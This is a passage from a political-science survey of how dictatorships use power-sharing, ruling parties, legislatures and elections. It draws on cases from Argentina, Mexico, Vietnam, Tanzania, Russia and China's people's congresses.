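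Meng and colleagues conclude that a calculating ruler will share power only under three conditions. Whoever asks for a share must be able to hurt him if he refuses and must be willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and sharing power must not take away so much of his rents and freedom that he would rather refuse and risk the consequences.

Allies can often hurt a ruler more at some times than at others. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, came to office without broad support and was easy to depose, so he had to share power early. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led a mass independence movement and could govern largely as he pleased. Withholding revenue can also threaten a ruler. In medieval Europe, merchants in the growing towns could hide their wealth from tax collectors, and many kings gave them charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade.

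The hardest question is whether allies will leave the ruler in power, and scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about it. Philip Roessler argues that promises there are so unreliable that bringing a rival ethnic group into the government mainly makes it easier for that group to stage a coup. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a leader when they give other elites access to the state, because access makes them stronger and leaves him less discretion over power and resources. Each may be right about different countries. In earlier work, Paine suggested that commitments were weakest in countries that had large states before colonisation, where slave raiding and war had left groups with little trust in one another. Groups in the government launch coups more often, and succeed more often, than groups outside it. But rulers tend to bring in the groups they already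 fear, so the difference may reflect how dangerous those groups already were.

The third condition is needed because, in Paine's model, a ruler may refuse to share power even when he knows that refusing will cause a revolt. A ruler who has lost office has no rents to enjoy, and many scholars assume that dictators put survival above everything else. Paine assumes instead that a ruler wants the largest total income over his lifetime. Sharing power makes his opponents stronger, and they cannot promise not to use their strength to demand more. If it would make them much stronger, he would rather fight now from a good position than bargain later from a bad one.

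Paine also finds that a ruler may put off a deal he is willing to make. His opponents have some reason to wait, because a later deal would strengthen them, so he can sometimes placate them with temporary concessions. In other cases, they revolt before the deal comes. These results come from a formal model and depend on what it assumes rulers want. If a ruler cares mainly about staying alive and out of prison, he should share power more readily than Paine predicts.

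Paine points out that a deputy is further from the centre of power than a senior minister. This may explain why rulers give out parliamentary seats more readily than the defence ministry, which many African leaders keep for themselves or for members of their own party. But if a seat gives a deputy little power to threaten the ruler, it also does little to help him enforce the ruler's promises. A parliament is therefore most likely to make those promises credible if its members have power of their own outside it.

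### Legislatures that change the ruler's bills

Argentina's last military dictatorship created such a body, the Legislative Advisory Commission, and staffed it with military officers. In March 1979 the government of General Jorge Rafael Videla sent the commission a bill to overhaul how the country shared its revenue. The provincial governors, who were also officers appointed by the regime, opposed it in letters and in meetings with the commission's members. Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) report in *Legislating with the autocrat?* that the commission rejected a crucial part of the bill.

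No opposition party had a seat on the commission, so co-optation of opponents cannot explain its influence. Both sides came from inside the regime, and they disagreed over how to divide the money, the central question in Boix and Svolik's model. The governors learned of the change before it became law and had somewhere to object. But one bill is not enough to show that they trusted Videla more as a result, or that he would have accepted defeat on a matter he cared about more.

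Bonvecchi and Simison's book, *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, argues that a legislature amends and rejects a significant share of the executive's bills where the regime's factions are evenly balanced, and has less influence where one faction dominates or the balance keeps shifting. According to DRCLAS, Harvard University's centre for Latin American studies, the book draws on new datasets and primary sources from past dictatorships in Argentina, Brazil and Spain. The argument is consistent with Boix and Svolik's view that institutions matter while the ruler's allies can still threaten him, but it measures influence by what happens to bills, which is closer to the daily work of a legislature than how long rulers last.

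Legislatures may amend a ruler's bills for several reasons. In Kuwait, where parliament sometimes passed laws against the ministers' wishes, the pressure came from elected deputies with followers of their own. In Argentina it came from governors whom the regime had appointed. A ruler with no strong view may also let a legislature settle a quarrel among his subordinates, in which case a recorded defeat for the executive would not have hurt him. The number of rejected bills is therefore better evidence that a legislature has influence than that it can hold the ruler to his promises. Better evidence of the latter would be a ruler giving up a bill that he badly wanted and that would have served him at his allies' expense. Videla's revenue bill may be an example, since it would have changed the rules by which the officers who governed the provinces received their money.

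## What a ruling party adds

Even the largest parliament has room for only a few thousand people, but a dictator depends on many more. He needs people to run the schools, factories and district offices, get voters to the polls and report on their neighbours. Few will ever be important enough to bargain with him. Paying them every year gives them some reason to want the regime to last, but a party can give them a stronger reason for the same money.

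### Service first, rewards later

Svolik explains how in *Why Authoritarian Parties?* (2012), a chapter of *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. He describes three practices that work together.

The first is that members serve before they are rewarded. Young members attend meetings, canvass and monitor their colleagues for little or no pay, while the good jobs and privileges go to people who have done this for years. The second is control over appointments, which in communist countries extended beyond the government to factories, universities and newspapers. Svolik opens the chapter with a remark by Voslensky, who wrote about the Soviet elite, that a party card did not guarantee success but nobody could have a career without one. The third is selective recruitment. Winning over convinced opponents would take too many benefits, so the ruler has the police deal with them, and the party recruits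 ambitious people who are sympathetic or at least indifferent. It also has to turn many people away, because membership would give no advantage if everyone had it.

A hypothetical career shows why the order of service and reward matters. A man of 25 could earn 10 a year outside the party until he is 55. If he joins, he earns 6 a year for the first ten years and 15 a year for the next twenty. He gives up 40 in the early years and gains 100 later, leaving him 60 better off. Without a party, the regime could give him the same 60 as a bonus of 2 a year. The table shows how much he still stands to gain beyond his outside wage if the regime survives, ignoring interest.

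| Years since joining | Party career | Yearly bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |

If the regime fell after ten years, the party member would lose 100 and the man with the bonus only 40, although the two arrangements cost the regime the same. The party member is loyal because he has earned a reward that he has not yet received. The wages he gave up do not themselves keep him loyal, since they are gone whatever he does. He does not have to believe in the party's ideas.

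The party can also get service from people it never rewards. If it promotes only half its members, joining is still worth 10 on average (half of 100, minus 40), so the party gets twenty years of cheap work for every good post it gives out.

The arrangement fails if recruits doubt that the regime will last. Even a recruit who is sure of promotion will join only if he thinks the regime has a better than 40 per cent chance of surviving to reward him. A member also has less to lose from the regime's fall if he expects to do well under the next government. Svolik notes that when party dictatorships become democracies, former party leaders often keep some of their political and economic influence.

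### Who guarantees the reward

Party members give their support before they receive their rewards, so they face the same commitment problem as the ruler's other allies, who cannot be sure he will keep his promises. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) argues that handing out favours cannot solve this problem, because a politician strong enough to force the ruler to keep his promises may overthrow him even if he does.

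Her solution is for the ruler to let a party decide who gets which post. If the party chooses the deputies, governors and judges, a politician who gets nothing this year can still expect a post later and a better one after that, without depending on the ruler's mood. The ruler can still purge people who become too powerful, but every purge lowers what the others expect to gain from loyalty, and after too many purges they will start to conspire again.

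Magaloni argues that dictators hold regular elections even when only their own party may run because elections force the ruler to refill posts at fixed intervals, which gives people lower down a chance to move up. She doubts Gandhi's view that a legislative seat gives an opponent influence over policy, because members of the ruling party have to vote as the leadership tells them and the ruler can usually ignore everyone else. She sees a seat as valuable mainly as a step in a career.

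The prospect of a governorship may not satisfy someone who could seize the presidency, so Magaloni thinks regular succession at the top matters most for senior figures. Her main example is Mexico, where an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, a former president who had just won a second term, in 1928. The next year Plutarco Elías Calles, who had just stepped down as president, founded the party that later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) to share power among the warlords who had won the Mexican Revolution. Magaloni argues that they accepted the deal only because Calles ruled out re-election, including his own.

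Calles still dominated the next three presidents from behind the scenes, until the fourth, Lázaro Cárdenas, exiled him in 1936. After that, presidents lost control when they left office. Until the end of the century, each served a single six-year term and picked his successor. A minister the president passed over could wait for the next round, so he had less reason to plot against the president. For this to work, the president had to let several powerful people believe they had a good chance of being chosen.

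Mexico also allowed other parties to run, which Magaloni interprets as a contract between the ruler and his own party. In a one-party state, a faction that challenges the ruler has to use force or risk arrest for organising against him. Where other parties are legal, it can leave and run against him, so he has to offer his factions more to keep them. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, Lázaro's son, left the PRI and ran for president against it in 1988. The party's oversized majorities were partly meant to convince politicians like him that leaving was hopeless. The contract holds only if the ruler cannot cancel the elections, and Magaloni expects ruling-party politicians to resist cancellation because they would all lose from it.

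### How long party regimes last

In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), a comparison of 163 authoritarian regimes, the political scientist Barbara Geddes gave an earlier explanation of why ruling parties hold together. The factions in a ruling party compete for the leadership, but each does better as a junior partner in government than it would outside it. A faction that leaves loses its jobs and contracts, and may bring down the regime that provided them. By contrast, many army officers in power care more about keeping the army united than about governing, and if they disagree they can go back to the barracks.

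Geddes found that single-party regimes break down and become democracies less often than military regimes or regimes built around one person. Magaloni found much the same in her own data for 1950 to 2000. She counts a regime as single-party if the ruling party holds every seat in the legislature, and as hegemonic-party if other parties hold some, as in Mexico.

| Type of regime | Share lasting more than ten years | Time until half had ended |
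|---|---|---|
| Single-party | 95% | about 30 years |
| Hegemonic-party | about 75% | 20 years |
| Military | under 10% | 5 years |

Single-party regimes were also much less likely to become democracies. On average, one in 150 did so each year, compared with one in 22 military regimes.

These estimates understate how long parties stay in power. When a single-party regime lets an opposition party into parliament, Magaloni counts it as the end of one regime and the start of another, even if the same people are still in charge. Many African and Asian ruling parties made this change in the 1990s. The difference in how long single-party and hegemonic-party regimes last fits her argument that legal opposition makes splits easier, but it may also reflect timing, since many hegemonic regimes date from after the Cold War, when foreign governments were pressing for elections.

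Magaloni's results also help explain why Gandhi found no significant link between institutions and how long dictators stay in power. Gandhi measured the tenure of individual rulers, so Mexico appears as a series of presidents who each lasted only six years, although its regime was one of the most durable in the world.

Neither Geddes nor Magaloni can show that parties cause regimes to last. Ambitious people join a party when they expect the regime to survive, so a strong party may be partly a result of a secure regime. Magaloni also argues that stable party rule is harder to establish where the ruler's opponents are strong and ideologically far from him, and that such countries tend to end up under military rule. If so, military regimes are short-lived partly because they govern the most divided countries.

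### Parties that die with their founder

Anne Meng, one of the political scientists who defined power-sharing so strictly, questions whether most ruling parties are strong enough to do any of this. In *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (2019), she tests a party's strength by whether it survives after its founding leader dies or leaves office. In data on dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2008, most ruling parties did not, including many that other researchers had classed as leading a single-party regime.

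This is a serious problem for Svolik's mechanism. If the founder is 60 when the man in the invented career joins, the man's well-paid years will come when the founder is between 70 and 90. If the party is likely to end with the founder, nobody should expect to collect the later reward that is supposed to make up for badly paid early service.

The test does not cover parties whose founders are still in office, and a party that collapsed when its founder died might still have helped him for decades. But the test does measure whether a party can keep its founder's promises, which is what members most need to know.

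Meng argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* that parties and legislatures are too common to explain why some dictatorships are more stable than others. In the data she uses, dictators had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time between 1946 and 2008. (The earlier figure of 68 per cent comes from a different list of dictatorships.) Yet in 44 per cent of leadership changes over the same period, the old leader lost power irregularly or the new one gained it that way.

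Tanzania and Guinea looked very similar after independence. Both were one-party states with a socialist president, a parliament that met regularly, and elections held on schedule. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania retired in 1985 and handed over to Ali Hassan Mwinyi, and his party has governed ever since, even after it legalised opposition parties in the 1990s. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré died during emergency heart surgery in 1984. Before his colleagues could settle on a successor, the army seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the National Assembly and abolished the constitution.

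Meng attributes the difference to rules and appointments that gave power to people other than the president. Under Nyerere, Tanzania's constitution came to include a limit on presidential terms and a clear order of succession that began with the vice-president. Presidents rarely changed their vice-president, so everyone knew who would take over. Sékou Touré had no term limit and no clear successor. For more than half his time in office he had neither a prime minister nor a defence minister, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. In Meng's view, a vice-president or defence minister who stays in his post gives the rest of the elite someone to unite behind if the president breaks his promises.

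The 2021 succession in Tanzania fits Meng's account. When President John Magufuli died, the year after her book came out, the vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him as the constitution required. But a rule that has worked before can be removed. Meng describes China as a highly institutionalised dictatorship, yet in 2018 its parliament abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to begin a third term as president in 2023.

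### Parties founded before and after taking power

A party's strength also depends on how it began. *All Power to the Party* (2020) finds that parties that came to power through revolution tend to be the strongest, and those created to support a sitting dictator the weakest. *Party Origins, Party Infrastructural Strength, and Governance Outcomes* (2024) explains why. A movement trying to overthrow a government has to build branches and recruit supporters before it has any jobs to give them, and its leaders keep using the organisation they know once in power. A president who already has an army and a budget needs a party much less. People who join his party can see that he controls the rewards, so they have reason to be loyal to him rather than to the party.

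A party founded before its leader takes power does not always outlast him. Sékou Touré's party in Guinea existed long before independence and led the campaign for it, but collapsed within days of his death. Magaloni's description of African independence parties may explain why. Many won their first elections easily against weak opponents and then banned their rivals, after which the president could govern with a small group of cronies. Having to fight a long struggle for power may therefore do more to make a party last than being founded early.

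Russia's ruling party, United Russia, is the best-known recent example of a party built around a sitting president. It formed in 2001, when a party that backed Vladimir Putin merged with a rival bloc led by powerful regional politicians. Ora John Reuter, who studied its development in *The Origins of Dominant Parties* (2017), argues that a ruler and the elite both commit to a party only when power is fairly evenly balanced between them. Very strong regional leaders would rather keep their independence, and a ruler has no need to share anything with very weak ones. In the 1990s Russia's governors were too strong to tie themselves to a national party. After 2000, Putin's popularity and rising oil revenue made joining more attractive, but he still needed the governors to deliver votes, and most of them eventually joined.

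Unlike the recruits in Svolik's account, these governors brought their own followings and did not have to spend years in badly paid service first. Putin has not tied himself to the party either. He chaired it from 2008 to 2012 without becoming a member, and ran for president as an independent in 2018 and 2024. Magaloni considers control of the most important appointments essential if a party's promises are to be credible, and United Russia does not have it. In the 2026 Duma election, for example, it was the Kremlin that let the Communists have two districts United Russia might have won.

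United Russia has not yet faced Meng's test, because the president it was built to support is still in office. Putin handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008, but became prime minister himself and took the presidency back in 2012. A constitutional amendment in 2020 allows him to stay until 2036. Ambitious politicians in Mexico knew that the president would be gone in six years, but those in Russia do not know when Putin will go, or whether the party will have any say in who replaces him.

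## Finding out what citizens and officials think

People whose careers depend on a ruler tend to tell him what he wants to hear. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes three long-serving rulers who misjudged events that mattered greatly to them. In the video of the Bucharest rally, Ceauşescu is plainly surprised by the crowd's anger. Mubarak seemed unaware of his own unpopularity the day before he fell in 2011. Vladimir Putin apparently relied on poor intelligence about Ukraine's army and his own when he ordered the invasion of 2022. Outsiders can only infer what these men believed, but all of them had police, party officials and informers reporting to them.

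### How fear hides opinions

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people publicly express views they do not hold because they fear the consequences of telling the truth. People differ in how much of this they will tolerate. According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), Kuran argued that a protest by a few dissidents can therefore encourage slightly more cautious people to join, who then encourage others.

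Suppose five neighbours all hate the regime. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third needs two, the fourth three and the fifth four. All five end up protesting. If the second neighbour needed two others instead of one, the first would protest alone. The ruler could learn from an informer that all five hate the regime and still not know whether one or all of them would protest.

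The more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust them when they say they support him, so he does not know how secure he is. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. More repression makes it worse, because it also silences people who might have warned him. His officials have reason to be cautious too, since a district chief who reports unrest may be admitting that he failed to prevent it.

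Egorov and Sonin explain why a ruler may not want better advisers. In their model, an adviser judges whether a threat to the ruler is serious, and the ruler's enemies offer the adviser a bribe to change sides. The ruler punishes an adviser who accepts, unless the enemies win. The adviser always recognises a serious threat but may mistake a harmless one for serious.

Suppose half of all threats are harmless and the adviser loses 10 if he is punished. A less competent adviser, who recognises only one harmless threat in five, is right 56 per cent of the time when he thinks a threat is serious, and he will change sides only for a bribe above 8. A more competent adviser, who recognises nine in ten, is right 91 per cent of the time and will change sides for anything above 1. The more competent adviser is more dangerous because he can better tell when the ruler is about to fall, so a nervous ruler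 may prefer the less competent one.

The ruler can also get information from newspapers or his secret services, but a free press informs citizens too, and secret services expect a share of power and money in return. Egorov and Sonin cite their earlier finding, with Sergei Guriev, that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, while oil makes no such difference in democracies. They conclude that a ruler with oil can manage while knowing less about what citizens think. Some rulers also tolerate small local protests, which show them where people are unhappy.

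### What a ruler needs to know

A ruler may want to know where people are discontented, which officials are incompetent or disloyal, and which policies are failing. Scholars credit different institutions with providing each kind of information.

Elections should be the best guide to discontent, because a secret ballot lets people express it anonymously. Scholars also expect elections to help rulers judge officials. Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, credit Geddes with the argument that elections expose corrupt local officials. A ruling party can also help rulers judge officials, because it watches its junior members for years before promoting them.

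Votes are much less useful for finding out which policies are failing, since voters cannot explain on a ballot paper why they are unhappy. A member of parliament can report that farmers in his province cannot sell their rice. Some scholars see deputies in China's people's congresses as informants of this kind, but the most detailed evidence comes from Vietnam.

### Questions to ministers in Vietnam

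Vietnam is a one-party state, and more than nine in ten delegates to its National Assembly belong to the Communist Party. Twice a year, delegates question the prime minister and other ministers live on state television. Malesky and Schuler analysed all 776 questions from four of these sessions after the 2007 election. Only 162 of the 493 delegates asked any. The researchers classed 31 per cent of the questions as critical, meaning that they contained a negative judgement of a minister, a ministry or the national government. To measure whether delegates spoke for their provinces, they also counted the questions that raised a local issue (17 per cent) and those that mentioned voters or constituents (20 per cent).

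Some of these exchanges gave ministers information they lacked. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran 2012) describes a delegate who complained that phone companies were overcharging customers. The minister responsible admitted that he knew nothing about it and asked other delegates to send him details. Delegates were also more critical when policy was going badly. During the economic crisis of March 2008, 58 per cent of the 87 questions to the finance minister were critical, compared with fewer than a quarter of those to the ministers of agriculture and industry, who received the most questions.

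The regime's rules strongly affect who speaks. Central bodies in Hanoi nominate some delegates, and provincial election boards nominate the rest. Malesky and Schuler estimate that full-time delegates nominated by the provinces asked about 2.5 questions each, while every other group averaged less than one. The leadership can get more or less criticism by changing the number of these delegates.

Delegates from provinces that depend on money from the central government were less critical than others. Malesky and Schuler see this as a sign that delegates respond to their voters, because people in the richer provinces have more reason to object to paying for the rest. But delegates from dependent provinces may also fear losing the money. If so, the leadership hears less criticism from those provinces even though people there may have just as much to complain about.

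Delegates can also pass on only what they know. *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes* (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at the Assembly's 2018 session in which some delegates received information about citizens' views. These delegates prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak than those who had not received it, although the evidence on what they said was mixed. Delegates would apparently use more information about public opinion than they have.

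The evidence that questions change policy is mostly anecdotal. For example, after delegates asked about cheating in university entrance exams, education officials merged them with the school-leaving exams. Some analysts think poor performances in question sessions contributed to the dismissal of two ministers.

### An experiment with publicity

Delegates asked their questions on live television, but it was hard for citizens to follow any one delegate. Most people saw only the highlights, the government could tell newspapers what not to report, and the transcripts were in files of 200 pages or more. In 2010, Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to make some delegates much easier to follow.

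They chose 144 delegates at random and gave each a page on the newspaper's website, leaving 318 others for comparison. They left out members of the Politburo, who were unlikely to react. Each page had the delegate's speeches and questions, and a scorecard that the newspaper updated daily during the June session. The scorecard showed how often the delegate spoke and criticised the government, and how this compared with other delegates. The pages had 1.3 million views before the session began.

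On average, publicity made no difference to how many questions delegates asked or how critical those questions were. The researchers then looked at internet access, because a delegate has more to fear from a web page if more people in his province can read it. Provinces had between 0.2 and 8.6 internet subscriptions per 100 people. For each additional subscription per 100 people, publicity reduced the number of questions a delegate asked by 0.18 and the share that were critical by 1.9 percentage points. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about 8 subscriptions per 100 people, delegates with pages asked one fewer question than those without, and their share of critical questions was more than 12 percentage points lower.

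In debates on bills, where delegates do not question ministers, those with pages spoke slightly more if they came from well-connected provinces. They seem to have wanted to look busy without embarrassing anyone.

The researchers chose delegates at random but did not assign internet access at random, which weakens this evidence because Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City differ from rural provinces in many ways. The results hold up after allowing for wealth, population and city status, but they rest on comparing the June session with the one just before it. When the comparison is with the average of the five earlier sessions, the effect of each additional subscription is only about a third as large for the number of questions and two-fifths as large for criticism.

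At the 2011 election, delegates with pages were about ten percentage points less likely to keep their seats, mainly because the authorities were less likely to renominate them, though the difference in nominations is only marginally significant. Among delegates without pages, each question a delegate asked was associated with a vote share almost five points higher, but this advantage disappeared among those with pages. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters were behind these results, and they think officials punished delegates who had embarrassed the leadership in public. This part of the study is tentative because, as they note, few delegates were at risk of punishment and those delegates were not chosen at random.

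A ruler who wants honest criticism from a parliament may have to limit how widely it spreads. He may tolerate a complaint about a minister while he controls who hears it, but punish the same complaint once it is easy to find and share. Co-optation works better in public, though, so a ruler who wants both would publicise who holds seats and keep much of the discussion out of sight.

### What a ruler can learn from votes

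Elections can give rulers information from people who would never approach a deputy. In *Elections, Information, and Policy Responsiveness in Autocratic Regimes*, Michael Miller (2015) compared election results and government spending across autocracies. After ruling parties did badly, governments tended to spend more on education and welfare and less on the military. He found no such change before elections, which suggests that governments were responding to the results rather than trying to buy votes. He also found no effect in countries rich in natural resources, as one would expect if their rulers depend less on citizens' cooperation.

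These rulers may not have learned anything new. A poor result also shows the opposition how much support it has, so a ruler who already knew he was unpopular might raise spending because his opponents had just found out. Miller's evidence shows that election results matter, but it cannot easily separate these two explanations.

Lisa Blaydes also argues that elections in Egypt helped the regime judge local bosses. A boss who could not get people to the polls, or whose district went to the opposition, might be incompetent or disloyal. The regime could make this judgment without knowing what voters really thought.

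Vietnam's 2007 election revealed differences between provinces in support for centrally nominated candidates. The leadership expected its 165 candidates to win and placed them in districts with weaker competition. Twelve lost anyway, all in provinces that pay more into the national budget than they receive.

### Whether fraud destroys the information

The main objection is that a ruler cannot learn much from a rigged election. Officials who want to please him inflate the figures, and voters who know this may stay at home or vote as they are told. He would then depend on the same frightened people who misinform him at other times.

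Vietnam's official turnout figures hide nearly all the variation that a ruler would want to see. In 2011 every province reported turnout above 98 per cent. Voting is compulsory, and officials, whose superiors judge them by turnout, let people vote on behalf of others. In a United Nations survey, the share of people who said they had voted ranged from 44 per cent in Tay Ninh to 90 per cent in Cao Bang. Some of the gap between the official and survey figures comes from people voting on behalf of relatives, so it does not measure fraud alone. Low turnout would be more informative where officials are free to report it, as some scholars argue it was in the Soviet Union. Even then, it can be hard to tell protest from indifference.

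Spoiled ballots are a little more useful. Their share ranged from zero to 5 per cent across Vietnam's districts in 2011, and officials whose superiors judge them by turnout have less reason to hide spoiled ballots. Spoiling a ballot is a fairly safe way to protest because voters can do it in secret. But some people spoil ballots by mistake, and the count misses everyone who is unhappy but votes as expected.

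Comparing districts is more promising, because a ruler does not need accurate totals to see where he is doing worse. Whether this works depends on how officials cheat. The table gives an invented example with two districts.

| District | True support | Both officials add 20 points | Officials add 5 and 35 points | Both report the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 80% | 65% | 98% |
| South | 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% |

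If both officials cheat equally, the ruler still sees that he is less popular in the south. If the southern official cheats much more, perhaps because he has more to hide, the ruler wrongly concludes that his own support is higher there. If both report the target, he learns nothing about either district. Changes over time are also informative only if officials cheat about as much at each election.

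A ruler learns more from an election if he rigs it himself than if local officials do. Vietnam's leaders know which candidates they put in easy districts, so they can allow for this when they read the results. They do not know how many votes a nervous local official has added. Rigging the list of candidates therefore destroys less information than rigging the count, as long as voters still have a real choice between the remaining candidates.

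Fraud does the least damage to the argument that elections reveal how hard officials work. Even a largely made-up result shows who can organise a district and who is willing to break the law for the regime. But this may have little to do with whether the official runs schools well or takes bribes. Judging officials by election results also makes it harder to learn about discontent, because it gives them more reason to inflate the results. In the invented example, the ruler might promote the southern official for his 75 per cent and overlook the district where most people oppose him.

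A ruler who only wants to know where he is unpopular could commission a secret opinion poll instead of holding an election, and AI monitoring might be another substitute. People may lie to a pollster for the same reasons they lie to the police, whereas a secret ballot gives them less reason to lie. But a poll can bypass the officials whose work it measures, and the ruler can keep a bad result to himself.

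## China's people's congresses

Chinese voters elect deputies directly only at the lowest two of five levels of government. Deputies at each of the top three levels are elected by those one level below. Voters therefore have less say in who sits in the national parliament than in Vietnam, where they elect the National Assembly directly, although the authorities approve the candidates. According to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People’s Congresses?* (2025), China has about 40,000 congresses and nearly 2.8 million deputies.

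### From the township to Beijing

Voters elect the congresses of townships and counties. In 2011, townships had 39,000 people on average and counties had 467,000. County congresses elect the municipal congresses, municipal congresses elect the provincial ones, and provincial congresses elect most members of the National People's Congress in Beijing. Nearly all deputies have other jobs, and their congresses meet rarely and briefly.

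In *Authoritarian Parochialism*, the political scientist Melanie Manion (2013) describes how the Communist Party controls these elections. Township and county elections have had secret ballots and competing candidates since 1979, and voters may nominate candidates themselves. But committees led by the Party vet the nominees and decide whose names go on the ballot, and candidates may not campaign. In the elections of 2001 to 2003, voters proposed 70 per cent of the nominees for township congresses and 53 per cent of the winners. Officials had probably arranged some of these nominations, but Manion thinks the vetting undermines the elections more. At higher levels, where only deputies vote, the Party finds it easier to get the result it wants.

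The National People's Congress has 2,878 deputies and meets in full for about a week each March. On paper it appoints and dismisses the country's leaders. Changhao Wei, a legal scholar who runs the website NPC Observer, told Tiezzi (2023) that the full congress has never voted down a bill, a work report or a nomination. The votes of March 2026 were typical. The government's report passed by 2,759 votes to 1, with two abstentions. The Supreme People's Court's report drew the most opposition, with 44 votes against and 15 abstentions (Changhao, 2026).

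A standing committee does most of the congress's work during the rest of the year. It has 163 members, according to Wikiwand's *National People's Congress*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. In 2025 it considered 40 draft laws and decisions and adopted 24 of them, according to its chairman's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026). It also heard 22 reports from the government and the courts, inspected how officials were enforcing five laws, and approved 97 changes of ministers and ambassadors.

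The standing committee can also strike down local rules that conflict with national law. Citizens and organisations sent it a record 6,705 requests for review in 2025. *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao, 2026) describes a challenge to a Shanghai rule that denied permanent residence to newcomers with a criminal record. The committee's lawyers found the rule unreasonable, and Shanghai dropped it in November 2025. The leadership learns from these requests what local officials are doing, without letting anyone vote against those officials.

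### Ten years without a session

The National People's Congress first met in 1954. *Reform without Liberalization* (O'Brien 1990) describes how Mao Zedong's political campaigns kept interrupting its development. The worst interruption was the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966 against much of his own party and state. Local congresses disappeared that year. The full national congress, which had last met in the winter of 1964 to 1965, did not meet again until January 1975.

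Mao stayed in power throughout, so a ruler whom his colleagues could no longer remove did not need a parliament to survive. After his death in 1976, his successors rebuilt the congresses. Manion writes that they were responding to the excessive concentration of power under Mao and wanted acceptable channels for political participation after years of mass campaigns. Their decision, like King Hussein's decisions to reopen Jordan's parliament, suggests that they found the institution useful.

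### Whom the deputies represent

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Kevin O'Brien held 39 interviews, many with deputies, to find out how deputies saw their job. The title of his 1994 article, *Agents and Remonstrators*, refers to two roles. Agents explain the state's policies to the people, while remonstrators take complaints to officials and urge them to put things right, without questioning the officials' authority to decide. According to Manion, O'Brien concluded that deputies saw themselves mainly as agents.

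Manion reached a different conclusion some twenty years later. She interviewed 65 deputies, officials and scholars in five provinces, and surveyed 5,130 deputies in 49 township, county and municipal congresses in Zhejiang, Hunan and Anhui. Asked which of three views was closest to their own, 60 per cent of the deputies surveyed said they should side with most of their constituents, who understand their own interests best. Another 23 per cent said deputies should obey the Party because it knows constituents' interests better, and 17 per cent said they should use their own judgement.

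Half the deputies said their most important duty was to solve practical problems for ordinary people, and fewer than 2 per cent chose explaining official policy, the main part of an agent's job. Most of the problems they described were local, such as a polluting factory or a road that needed building. A township deputy represented 726 people on average and reported helping with about eight problems a year, while a municipal deputy represented 11,203 people and reported helping with about three.

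Manion compares this to pork-barrel politics in the United States, where members of Congress win public money for their districts. Chinese deputies have even more reason to concentrate on local projects. They cannot campaign on policy, those who are Party members may not publicly oppose Party decisions, and official records do not show how each deputy voted. But a deputy can get a road built, which voters can see, without challenging anyone.

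Deputies have a reason to exaggerate in such a survey. Manion checked their answers by asking residents of some of the townships how often they contacted their deputies, and the two groups' answers roughly matched. This supports the claim that people bring their problems to deputies, but it does not show how often deputies solve them. Manion thinks deputies overestimate their own importance.

The political scientist Rory Truex argues that the Party encourages national deputies to speak for their constituents on ordinary matters but not on political ones, which he calls "representation within bounds". His book, *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), supports the argument with data on the deputies' backgrounds and behaviour. The Diplomat reports that research on the congresses also generally finds that deputies pass on public opinion about schools, health care, jobs and the environment but keep quiet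 on sensitive subjects. The Party thus hears about many problems it can fix without giving a platform to people who want to change who governs.

A deputy's background also seems to affect how many bills they sponsor. Feng, Hou and Liu found in *Underrepresented Outperformers* that women held 23 per cent of the seats in the national congress of 2013 to 2018 but sponsored 44 per cent of the bills.

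### What a seat is worth to a company

Some deputies most clearly represent their own companies. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, found that more than 500 national deputies were chief executives and asked whether holding a seat helped their companies. This is hard to tell because the Party may prefer executives whose companies are already successful.

He therefore compared these companies with others that had no deputy, weighting the others so that as a group they matched the deputies' companies on financial measures from before the 2008 to 2012 congress. He then compared how the two groups changed once the congress began. A seat added 1.5 percentage points to returns and 3 to 4 points to operating profit margin in a given year. For example, a company that would have earned an operating profit of 10 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales without a deputy would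 have earned 13 or 14 with one.

This method accounts only for differences that appear in the financial data. If the Party chose executives whose industries it was about to support, some of the gain would have come without the seat. Truex also found that the gain came mainly from the reputation a seat brings, not necessarily from influence over policy. If he is right, seats are a cheap way to reward businesspeople, because banks, investors and customers provide much of the benefit. In Kuwait, by contrast, rents came largely from the state's oil money.

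Some candidates bribe deputies to win seats. Truex (2016) describes Huang Yubiao, a property tycoon who wanted to join the provincial congress in Hunan. Before deputies in the city of Shaoyang voted on 2 January 2013, Huang gave 320 of them 1,000 yuan each. He needed 267 votes and got 241, so at least 79 of the deputies he paid did not vote for him. He then asked for the bribes back, secretly filmed the deputies returning them and published the story online.

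Because the election was indirect, Huang had to win over only a few hundred deputies, while candidates in Egypt under Mubarak had to win over thousands of ordinary voters. The Party's control was strong but incomplete. The city government nominated 97 candidates, and 76 of them won, but Huang was among those who lost.

### How officials use deputies

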